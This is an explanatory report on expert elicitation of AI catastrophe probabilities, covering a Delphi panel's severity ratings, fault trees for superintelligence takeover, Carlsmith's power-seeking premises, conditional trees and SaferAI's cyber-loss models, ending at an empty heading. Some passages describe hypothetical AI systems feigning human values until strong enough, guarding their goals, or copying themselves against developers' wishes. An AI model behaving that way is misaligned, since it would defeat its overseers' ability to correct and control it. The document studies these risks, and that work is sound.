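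| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what an AI can do, such as deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, the system's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

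The order of the five is uncertain, because their mean severities lie within 0.05 of each other and all five intervals include 17 and 18 per cent. The order also depends on the measure. Panellists gave AI that pursues its own goals roughly a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, well above their figure for false information, but its mean severity was lower. False information probably ranks so high because few panellists thought its harm would be small.

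Mean severity fell for all 24 risks in the mitigation scenario, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The panel still put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities (12 per cent), weapons and cyberattacks (12 per cent), environmental harm (12 per cent), power centralisation (11 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent. Panellists attributed the remaining risk to causes that safety measures don't address. One argued that the companies developing AI are best placed to capture its benefits, so the concentration of power reinforces itself.

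The organisers suggest that the largest drops may simply reflect higher starting probabilities, and that their design can't separate this from a belief that some risks are easier to reduce. Starting probabilities can't fully explain the drops, though, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities or weapons, yet its probability fell by more than half while theirs fell by a little over two-fifths. One panellist thought developers could calm the race fairly easily, for instance by jointly owning an insurance company and using it to police each other. The wording may also have contributed, since if companies and governments all make reasonable efforts, the race has already eased.

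### What an average of 21.5 per cent hides

MIT's *Delphi findings* website wrongly describes a chart of the severity ratings as showing the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic". Panellists divided points among the severity levels, and the figure of 21.5 per cent is the average share of points they gave to the catastrophic level.

A few very high answers can raise an average like this a lot, as the earlier example of the five experts showed. The 95 per cent intervals allow a rough check on whether that happened here. They measure the uncertainty in the average, but they can also be used to estimate how much the panel members disagreed. If about 120 people answered, an interval 9.5 points wide implies a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance between an answer and the average) of about 26 points. Since no answer can be below zero, a standard deviation larger than the average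 means that the answers were lopsided, with many low figures and some very high ones.

A minority of high answers can pull an average far above the median. In an invented panel of 120 people where 24 say 80 per cent and 96 say 7 per cent, the average is 21.6 per cent and the interval is almost the same as the real one, but the median is 7 per cent. The real answers may well be less extreme. The organisers report that panellists differed sharply over how much probability to put on catastrophe, but they give only averages, not medians. A typical panellist's estimates were probably lower than the headline figures.

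### Where catastrophe begins

More than a million deaths and 100 billion dollars of losses are on the same level of the scale. A million deaths in five years would be among the worst disasters of the century, while 100 billion dollars is about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Spread over the five years of the forecast, that loss is 20 billion dollars a year.

Several panellists did that division and concluded that losses from AI were already catastrophic. One wrote that financial scams using AI already cost more than 20 billion dollars a year, and another said the same of cyberattacks involving AI. A third pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was going well overall. Anyone who reasons this way should put nearly all of their points on the top level,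 and such answers presumably help explain the high averages.

The threshold for the top level was originally 10 billion dollars. The organisers tested the survey on six experts, who thought aloud as they filled it in, and found that ordinary losses could trigger the top level, because the yearly damage from some risks had already passed 10 billion. They raised the threshold to 100 billion. The "severe" level still ended at 10 billion, so a panellist who expected losses of 50 billion had to round up or down. The organisers considered adding a sixth level to fill this gap, but decided that the added precision was not worth the effort.

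They also did not settle whether to count gross or net harm. One panellist asked if the survey meant the total harm or the difference from a world without AI, citing a formula for kidney function that works worse for some groups of patients. Some of them miss out on a transplant because of it, but the alternative may be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. Panellists also differed widely in how much of a harm with many causes they attributed to AI. One, commenting on the loss of a shared reality, counted trade wars, deaths from Covid and the war in Ukraine.

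The severity levels may not match across the ten areas of harm either. The organisers concede that an authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also accept that panellists may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. They argue that comparing such different risks requires some common measure, and that they adapted the best scales available. They say that fixing the problem would take a separate Delphi on severity alone.

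The problem is worst for environmental harm, where the scale defines catastrophe as continent-wide devastation or global ecological collapse. The 34 panellists gave this risk a 12 per cent chance of causing catastrophe by 2030 even with mitigations, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. They were probably counting financial losses, or AI's contribution to existing climate change, which one panellist described as "already severe without AI", since it's hard to believe they expected data centres to do this much damage in five years.

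### Who answered

The organisers could track replies only from people invited through the database or nominated by colleagues. They invited 826 people by these routes, and 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The other 109 or so of the 272, about two in five, apparently came through the public form or the organisers' networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are likely to worry about it, and the organisers agree that this may have raised the estimates. Their rule that people rate only what they know may have raised them further, since researchers often choose a field because they think it matters.

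Of the panellists who gave a region, 79 per cent came from North America or Europe and two came from Africa. Only nine panellists worked for a frontier AI company. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the organisers say it had no influence on the data or analysis.

The organisers chose specialists over superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, because they doubted that generalists could tell 24 technical risks apart. They acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Participants in forecasting contests such as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but they were forecasting a far worse event, with a death toll of roughly 800 million or more. The choice of panel therefore can't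 explain the whole gap between those figures and the Delphi's.

To check the panel's figures, the organisers compare them with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus and describe the results as broadly consistent, to within a factor of ten. This is weak support, because an estimate of 10 per cent would pass the same test against anything from 1 to 100 per cent. The Metaculus question also covers a different event, in which AI causes a thousand deaths or 200 billion dollars of losses. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the panel's, and its threshold for losses is twice as high.

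### Why the 24 figures do not add up

If each of the 18 risks has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and they are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. Adding the probabilities gives 180 per cent, which is impossible. The organisers warn against both calculations because they never asked how likely at least one catastrophe was, and the outcomes are probably correlated.

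The risks also overlap by design. Slattery, in an MIT Sloan article, called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". For example, a race to release AI might lead a company to skip safety tests, and someone might then use its system to build a weapon. Panellists could have had the same disaster in mind when rating competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. One panellist refused to give much weight to the lack of transparency in AI systems, because its effects would show up under other risks. Another called interactions between many AI agents more a catalyst than a risk in its own right.

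So the ratings can't give a total probability of catastrophe. Taken literally, they imply only that the total is at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for the highest-rated risk. Even that minimum mixes answers from different people, because no one rated every risk.

The organisers say on the study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that most established frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable". The frameworks that the paper cites are American guidelines on dam safety, a field in which engineers can draw on records of floods and of dams that failed. The organisers describe their own percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and they call 10 per cent a convenient reference level that small changes to the scale could push a risk above or below. If those cautions are right,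 the comparison with dams needs more support than they give it. The ratings support a weaker claim, that many people who study these risks think large losses from AI are quite likely within five years.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panellists also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Users and "affected stakeholders", people subject to AI decisions, had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. The stakeholders' responsibility ratings were mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI were rated 4 or 5 for responsibility on almost every risk, as were governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data were among the least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

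The organisers argue that this leaves the people who could prevent harm with too little reason to do so, because slowing down for safety burdens the developer and benefits everyone else. They add that a similar split is normal in other fields. Aircraft failures endanger passengers, and engineers and regulators have to prevent them, but aviation has binding standards and liability to connect the two groups, which AI mostly lacks.

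Some panellists disagreed about what responsibility meant. One compared general-purpose AI to a knife, and argued that a manufacturer held responsible for every stabbing would end up making blunt knives. Another thought regulators shouldn't be called responsible for fraud, since a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. On privacy, a panellist with experience of running AI products put the main burden on the company that deploys a system, because it decides what data to collect and how long to keep it. The survey used a single rating to cover whether an actor ought to act, whether it can, and whether it helps to cause the harm, and the organisers regret not asking about these separately. They also see the disagreement over responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more evidence would not settle.

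These ratings are also the only ones to which the organisers applied a consensus threshold. They didn't apply one to severity, so it would be wrong to say that the experts reached consensus on an 18-risk list. To meet the threshold, a panel needs 90 per cent of its answers within one point of the median. It also needs over 60 per cent exactly on the median according to the main text, but only over 50 per cent according to the supplement. The panel of twenty in the earlier example, with 60 per cent on the median, just missed the main text's threshold but would pass the supplement's.

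The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median vulnerability of 5, but on 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. The organisers conclude that experts agree most on who is highly vulnerable. The consensus rule probably contributes to this difference. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that more than half of the panel chose 5, which automatically meets the supplement's second condition, whereas a median of 3 is possible when hardly anyone chose 3. But the other condition is easier to meet when the median is 3, because it then allows answers of 2, 3 and 4, so some of the difference in agreement is likely to be real.

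All 272 panellists also chose up to three risks that worried them most, from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), loss of consensus reality (21.6) and dangerous capabilities (21.6). The top risk was chosen only about twice as often as the 12.5 per cent expected if everyone had picked three at random. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. The organisers suggest that people may weigh things the severity scale leaves out, or may be swayed by prominent risks outside their own field.

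### How far the ratings moved

A Delphi is meant to let panellists change their minds, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how far the ratings moved between rounds. The organisers have published their data, so others can calculate this. The supplement includes some of the panellists' written reasons, and several describe a change of mind.

After reading the others' comments, one panellist raised their rating of education's vulnerability to interactions between AI agents by two steps, from "minimally" to "highly", because schools already use tutoring bots, writing assistants and grading systems, which could spread each other's errors. Another moved developers of general-purpose AI from "highly" to "primarily" responsible for people's loss of autonomy. A third raised the severity ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that many disasters could be traced to corners cut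 in a race.

One panellist moved away from the group, raising several vulnerability ratings for overreliance because the others had rated it low, and arguing that AI is right so often that people stop checking it. Others refused to change their ratings. "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating", wrote a panellist who considered every actor highly vulnerable to false information. All the excerpts that give the direction of a change describe an increase. This doesn't show that the averages rose, because the organisers picked the excerpts for clarity and variety, and most of those that describe a change concern vulnerability or responsibility, not the chance of catastrophe.

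Measuring how far ratings moved between rounds would take some care. The organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save effort, so an unchanged rating may reflect either conviction or fatigue. A fair comparison would also have to exclude the 58 people who dropped out, since their departure could shift an average without anyone changing their mind. Panellists may also have had only one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing the group's answers. The supplement shows feedback on vulnerability for the second and third rounds, but on severity only for the third.

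The later rounds exposed questions that panellists had read differently. The scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the organisers told panellists rating "AI welfare" to adapt the human rights column. The comments showed that some were judging harm to AI and others harm to people, and the organisers dropped that risk from the main charts. RAND's organisers had rewritten their question about the IQ machine when the panel found it vague, but this panel's scale never gained a level for losses between 10 and 100 billion dollars, even though one panellist had asked where to put such a loss.

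## Eliciting the inputs of causal models of AI catastrophe

The MIT and Queensland panellists gave each risk a single probability of catastrophe. That number doesn't show how a panellist thinks the catastrophe would happen, and two people who both say 5 per cent may disagree about every step leading to it. Some researchers therefore build risk models, which are chains or networks of steps leading to harm, and put a probability on each step. People can then see where they disagree, and researchers can gather evidence on some of the steps even if they can't on the catastrophe itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists claims of this sort. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, and researchers can test existing systems for this knowledge.

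The approach comes from engineering. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and branches downwards into the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means every failure below it has to happen, and an OR gate means one is enough. Reactor engineers could look up how often pumps and valves fail, but the inputs to models of AI catastrophe have to come from people's judgment. Most of these models need more inputs than experts have supplied.

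### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis*, drew a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which an AI far more intelligent than people takes control of the world. They start from a "seed" AI that can improve its own software or hardware. Each version builds a more capable one, a process known as takeoff, until the result is a superintelligence. Catastrophe then requires six conditions, and AND gates join all of them:

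1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, meaning that nothing stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree grows quickly below this level. People might try to make the goals safe by mathematical proof before launch, by training the AI during takeoff, or in some other way. Each approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong, and each failure could happen before or during takeoff. That makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries under the fourth condition alone, and anyone eliciting the inputs would need a probability for each.

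Barrett and Baum were also unsure how some of the entries combine, so they marked two gates "AND/OR?". One of these joins the safety measures that people build into the seed AI and the measures they take during takeoff. If either set is enough to keep the goals safe, the goals become unsafe only when both fail. If both sets are needed, the goals become unsafe when either fails. Suppose each set fails with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The chance of unsafe goals is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in the first case and 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51 in the second. Panel members could agree on every input probability and still differ by more than a factor of five on the chance of unsafe goals, so an organiser would also have to ask them about the structure of the tree.

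Barrett and Baum took the structure of their diagram from published work on superintelligence and left the probabilities for later, because many were too uncertain to quantify without much more research. They argued that the diagram was still useful because it shows where an intervention would act. For instance, a board that reviews risky research might stop a project that needs a large dedicated team more easily than an AI that emerges from existing networks.

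### Where Bostrom and Goertzel disagree

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used the tree to locate a disagreement between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers of the AGI-09 assessment. They matched three of the disputed points to conditions in the tree:

- **Containment.** Bostrom expects that a moderately intelligent AI could pretend to share human values until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Goertzel thinks that keeping up such a web of lies is too hard for an AI at that stage, so people would notice its bad values and step in.
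- **Goals that people give the AI.** Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to build in, and that an AI with a simple aim, such as counting grains of sand, is easier to make. Goertzel considers human values harder to learn than most concepts, but within reach.
- **Goals that the AI gives itself.** Bostrom expects an AI to protect its present goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants them. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on common values, which might or might not suit people.

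| Condition | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | – |

Baum and colleagues inferred these figures from the two men's writings and chose the weights according to which arguments they found more convincing. With those weights, the chance of catastrophe comes to about 25 per cent. They said they had put little effort into the numbers, which they meant as an illustration. They also set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1 for convenience, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI. They therefore considered 25 per cent too high, possibly by orders of magnitude.

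The component estimates are more informative than the totals. Bostrom's figure is 1.2 times Goertzel's for containment, 2.25 times for the goals that people give the AI, and 1.9 times for the goals it gives itself. Most of the fivefold gap between their totals therefore comes from the two questions about goals. If the figures represent their views fairly, a discussion between the two men would do best to focus on those questions, and whether a young AI can lie well would matter much less.

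The model also helps explain why Bostrom and Goertzel recommend different precautions. Bostrom favours isolating the project from the outside world, while Goertzel thinks an AI that mixes with people is less likely to go wrong. Suppose isolation cuts the chance that containment fails from 0.5 to 0.3, but raises the chance that people fail to make the AI's goals safe from 0.4 to 0.7, because the AI sees less of human life. The product of the two probabilities rises from 0.20 to 0.21, so isolation does not reduce the risk.

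### A map of the whole debate

A fault tree traces the causes of one accident, and Barrett and Baum's tree covers one route to it. Other researchers have used causal maps, which are diagrams that link many causes and consequences. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes how organisations draw such a map and then look for central events, clusters and feedback loops.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier, David Manheim and others, summarises the largest map of this kind for AI catastrophe. It builds on an earlier diagram by Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team read the literature, consulted researchers and drew the disputed questions as linked points. An arrow means that the answer to one question should change your estimate for another, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, whether advanced AI will pursue its own goals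 should change your estimate of whether it will try to modify itself or design a successor. That should change your estimate of how fast it could improve, and therefore of the chance of catastrophe.

The project's second half was to add experts' probabilities to the map and let users replace them with their own. Software would draw values at random from the distributions, run the model many times and report how often each kind of catastrophe occurred. It could use one group of experts or a weighted average of them all. When the team began publishing the map in 2021, this half was still mostly a plan. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post in the same series, treated elicitation as related but distinct work and asked readers what would be useful and how to proceed.

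The team tried the software on an argument that already had numerical estimates, Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating this kind of modelling, reproduces the diagram, which shows Carlsmith's steps as an "inside view", estimates based on outside comparisons, and weights for combining the two.

### Carlsmith's six premises

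Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated the report in 2021 and published it as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He puts less weight than Barrett and Baum do on a sudden takeoff or on one AI coming to dominate the world. His subject is AI systems that can plan, understand their own situation strategically and outperform the best people at powerful tasks such as research or persuasion. He asked whether such systems would seek power that nobody meant them to have, and gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

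| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways, causing perhaps a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
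| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is therefore about 5 per cent by 2070, for this route only. According to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent a year later. Modest changes to the inputs can double a product like this. If both of his 40 per cent answers rose to 56 per cent and nothing else changed, the result would be 10.1 per cent.

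Open Philanthropy invited reviews from philosophers, AI safety researchers and others, and published a dozen of them with the reviewers' probabilities. Superforecasters later estimated the same premises. Among the reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest overall probability, 0.00002 per cent, or one in five million. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligence, gave the highest, at more than 77 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report's reasoning and agreed that the chance was at least 5 per cent, but thought that number was much too low.

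The two totals differ by a factor of almost four million, although both men had read the same report with its six premises. Agreeing on the steps evidently does not bring people closer on the probabilities. It may even widen the gap, because someone slightly more doubtful at every step ends up far more doubtful in total. The reviewers also worked separately and had no organised second round in which to respond to each other's numbers.

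### Why long chains give low numbers

The more steps an argument has, the lower the product of their probabilities tends to be. An expert who avoids giving any step more than 90 per cent cannot give a six-step catastrophe more than 53 per cent, or a twenty-step one more than 12 per cent, however worried they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the resulting underestimate the multiple-stage fallacy.

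Soares objected that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as something that requires many things to go wrong, when it may be more natural to think of many separate ways it could happen. Another reviewer similarly complained that Carlsmith asked how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, when he could have asked what it takes to make one very unlikely. Suppose lasting safety requires researchers to work out how to build AI that does not seek power (60 per cent), every major developer to use the method (70 per cent), and governments to stop anyone from cheating (80 per cent). The chance of lasting safety is then 34 per cent. The remaining 66 per cent isn't comparable to Carlsmith's 5 per cent, because falling short of lasting safety isn't the same as catastrophe. But an outcome that requires a list of steps will look unlikely, and the person who writes the list chooses whether that outcome is catastrophe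 or safety.

Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result for a chain of any length if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The difficulty is that people have to imagine a world where those steps have happened and revise their beliefs accordingly.

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that controlling advanced AI is very hard. If it is, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each step considered alone therefore has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6 per cent. But once the first step has happened, you should strongly suspect that control is hard and raise your probability for the second step to 82 per cent. The later steps come to about 90 per cent each, so the correct product is 27 per cent, about seventeen times the first estimate.

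One step in Carlsmith's chain can also make the next less likely. For example, a trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into acting. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities, which in principle allow for both effects, but nobody can tell from a reviewer's number whether the reviewer imagined the earlier steps having happened.

Jackson and colleagues found that most newer models still assume their inputs are independent. This is rarely justified, because an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at the others. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45. Asking experts about every pair soon becomes impractical, and their answers may be so uncertain that they make the model worse. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for having few inputs.

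### Averaging before or after multiplying

When several experts estimate the probabilities in the same chain, the organiser can average their answers at each step and multiply the averages, or multiply each expert's answers and average the products. Baum and colleagues averaged at each step. With equal weights on Bostrom and Goertzel, their method gives 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725, or about 26 per cent. Averaging the two experts' products, 0.51 and 0.10, gives 31 per cent.

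The gap can be much larger, and it can go in either direction:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Average the steps, then multiply | Multiply, then average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more worried at both steps | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Each is worried at a different step | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

In the second case both experts think the catastrophe has a 9 per cent chance, but averaging their estimates for each step gives the panel a figure nearly three times as high.

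As with the pooling rules, the right order depends on why the experts differ. If only one of them has the correct picture of the world, it is correct to multiply each expert's probabilities first and then average the products. If each could independently be right about some steps and wrong about others, it makes sense to average the experts' probabilities at each step and then multiply. Baum and colleagues supposed that one of the two men was right on each point separately, which fits their choice, though they admitted that both could be wrong. For AI, the first case seems closer to the truth, since a person who expects AI to be hard to control tends to be pessimistic at several steps.

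Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities would avoid the choice, because the result is the same in either order. But the probabilities of a step happening and not happening may no longer add up to 1. For answers of 0.9 and 0.1, both are 0.3.

### Is it better to ask about the outcome directly?

Given these traps, one could instead ask experts directly about the outcome. Some critics of cybercrime models have argued that security specialists who know an AI well would estimate the yearly damage better than any calculation from its parts. Jakub Krys, a co-author of Jackson and colleagues' paper, replied that the standard textbook on eliciting probabilities cites three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in which more detailed questions produced better judgments. He conceded that the studies are old and may not carry over to AI, and suggested comparing the two approaches. Nobody could make that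 comparison for the chance of extinction, because there is no outcome to score the answers against.

Krys's other, stronger point is that a model should also show where the risk comes from, so that people know which safeguards to work on, and one overall number can't do that. For this purpose the total may not need to be accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models could give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which is often what a decision-maker wants to know. They add that a model covering only selected scenarios gives something like a lower bound on the risk. Such a bound is suitable for comparing safeguards, but not for claiming that a system is safe.

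Workshop participants were sceptical of making the models more detailed to fix their faults. Where the evidence is poor, extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Another response is to stop insisting on single probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends additional ways of handling uncertainty where there is little evidence. Even simple ranges show how uncertain the overall estimate is. If an expert can say only that each of six steps has between a 50 and a 90 per cent chance, multiplying these gives an overall probability between 1.6 and 53 per cent.

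### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, used interviews with 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters to identify early events worth watching. Interviewers started from the question of whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and looked for nearer events that would change the person's answer. The result is a conditional tree, a simplified network of forecasting questions. The study assessed 75 questions by their value of information, meaning how much a forecaster would expect to learn about extinction from the answer.

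Suppose you put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent, and think there is a 20 per cent chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself to other computers against its developer's wishes. You would raise your estimate of extinction to 15 per cent if this happened and lower it to 2.5 per cent if it didn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. Learning whether it happened would change your estimate by an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 percentage points.

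An event with a 1 per cent chance of happening that would raise your estimate to 50 per cent sounds far more important. However, it probably won't happen, and its absence would barely lower your estimate, so the average change is only 0.9 percentage points. A good question needs both a strong link to the outcome and a real chance of being answered either way.

Questions from the interviews had a higher value of information than AI questions from existing forecasting platforms, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in forty. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the four most informative questions to the public, along with a final question about whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters can also give forecasts for 2100 that assume each of the four events did or did not happen.

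The value of information depends on the forecasters' own beliefs, so a question can score highly because they are wrong about what its answer would tell them. Nobody will be able to check the link to extinction until 2100. Forecasters are also hard to compare. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* treats a conditional question as one parameter in a person's model of the world, and notes that people build their models from different parts. A question that settles the forecast for one person may have no place in another's model. The institute found a disagreement this deep in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, where worried experts put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups worked together to find the questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds most.

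### Models of 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent quantitative work concerns criminals or states misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* selects specific scenarios and estimates how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The other proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. The network is meant to show whether a cyber threat from AI has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as a pause in deployment.

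A Bayesian network handles dependence between steps properly, but it needs many more judgments. An event with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also has no loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. In a third framework, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors trace how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, choose risk bands instead of exact probabilities, and write down their assumptions.

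Workshop participants expected the field to need several models, as climate science does. If models built on different assumptions give similar answers, people can be more confident in them. If the answers differ, the assumptions behind the difference deserve attention. Modelers could handle Barrett and Baum's uncertain gates this way, by building one version of the tree for each reading.

Modellers of cyberattacks can also build their chains from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Anyone modelling loss of control, the disaster Bostrom and Goertzel argued about, therefore still has to decide what the steps are before asking an expert how likely they are.

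## Estimating harm from AI benchmark scores with expert panels

People who model cyberattacks can use benchmarks that test some of the skills involved, as well as a catalogue of attack steps. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, relies on experts to estimate harm from benchmark scores. Its researchers describe a benchmark task to cybersecurity experts and ask what would change if criminals had a model that could solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute has put similar questions to experts on biological risk, and a later experiment has tested some of their forecasts.

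### From a test score to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes SaferAI's method, which has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack. SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, from which it picked nine that seemed realistic, distinct and likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a chain of smaller steps.
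3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, mostly from crime data, incident reports and case studies.
4. Choose benchmarks as indicators of what AI can do, and pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from each.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if the attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Simulate the whole chain to get a distribution of yearly losses.

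Multiplying the four factors gives the yearly loss. Suppose 10 gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 5 per cent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The yearly loss is 10 × 200 × 0.05 × $500,000, or $50 million. If AI raises every factor by a fifth, the loss doubles to about $104 million, although the usual problems of multiplying estimates apply.

An expert reviews the baseline figures for the world without AI. SaferAI tested whether such a review would catch mistakes by sending one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three.

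The choice of indicators is probably the weakest part of the method. SaferAI's cyber models use two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. Neither tests, for instance, whether a model can deceive people. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for that, so it used the same two, assuming that a model good at these tasks would be more capable in general. An expert may therefore have to estimate the size of a ransom from a model's success at hacking exercises.

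### Four numbers for every estimate

SaferAI collects the estimates using the IDEA protocol. In each of its two rounds, experts estimate each factor at each level of AI capability. For each estimate, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Experts choose their own confidence level because the protocol's developers believe this reduces overconfidence.

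Suppose an expert's best guess for a probability is 30 per cent, with a lowest plausible value of 20, a highest of 50, and 80 per cent confidence in that range. SaferAI's software looks for a curve that matches these four numbers. A good match peaks at 30 per cent and has about 80 per cent of its area between 20 and 50. Its mean is about 32 per cent, above the best guess because the range extends further up than down.

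For probabilities, the software uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve that runs from 0 to 1. A quantity such as the number of gangs can exceed 1, so the software uses a PERT distribution, a version of the same curve that runs from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b*. If the curve peaks at *m*, its mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. For example, if a curve for the number of gangs peaks at 20 and runs from 10 to 120, its mean is (10 + 80 + 120) / 6 = 35. The long upper tail raises the mean well above the expert's best guess of 20.

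The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. In effect, it multiplies each expert's estimates before averaging across experts, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. But SaferAI's models treat the number of gangs and the chance of success as unrelated, even though more gangs would presumably try an attack that AI had made more likely to work.

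The resulting distribution shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly losses, not how much losses vary from one year or one attack to the next. SaferAI therefore expects to underestimate the risk where a few enormous attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends modelling those separately.

### The 2025 pilot

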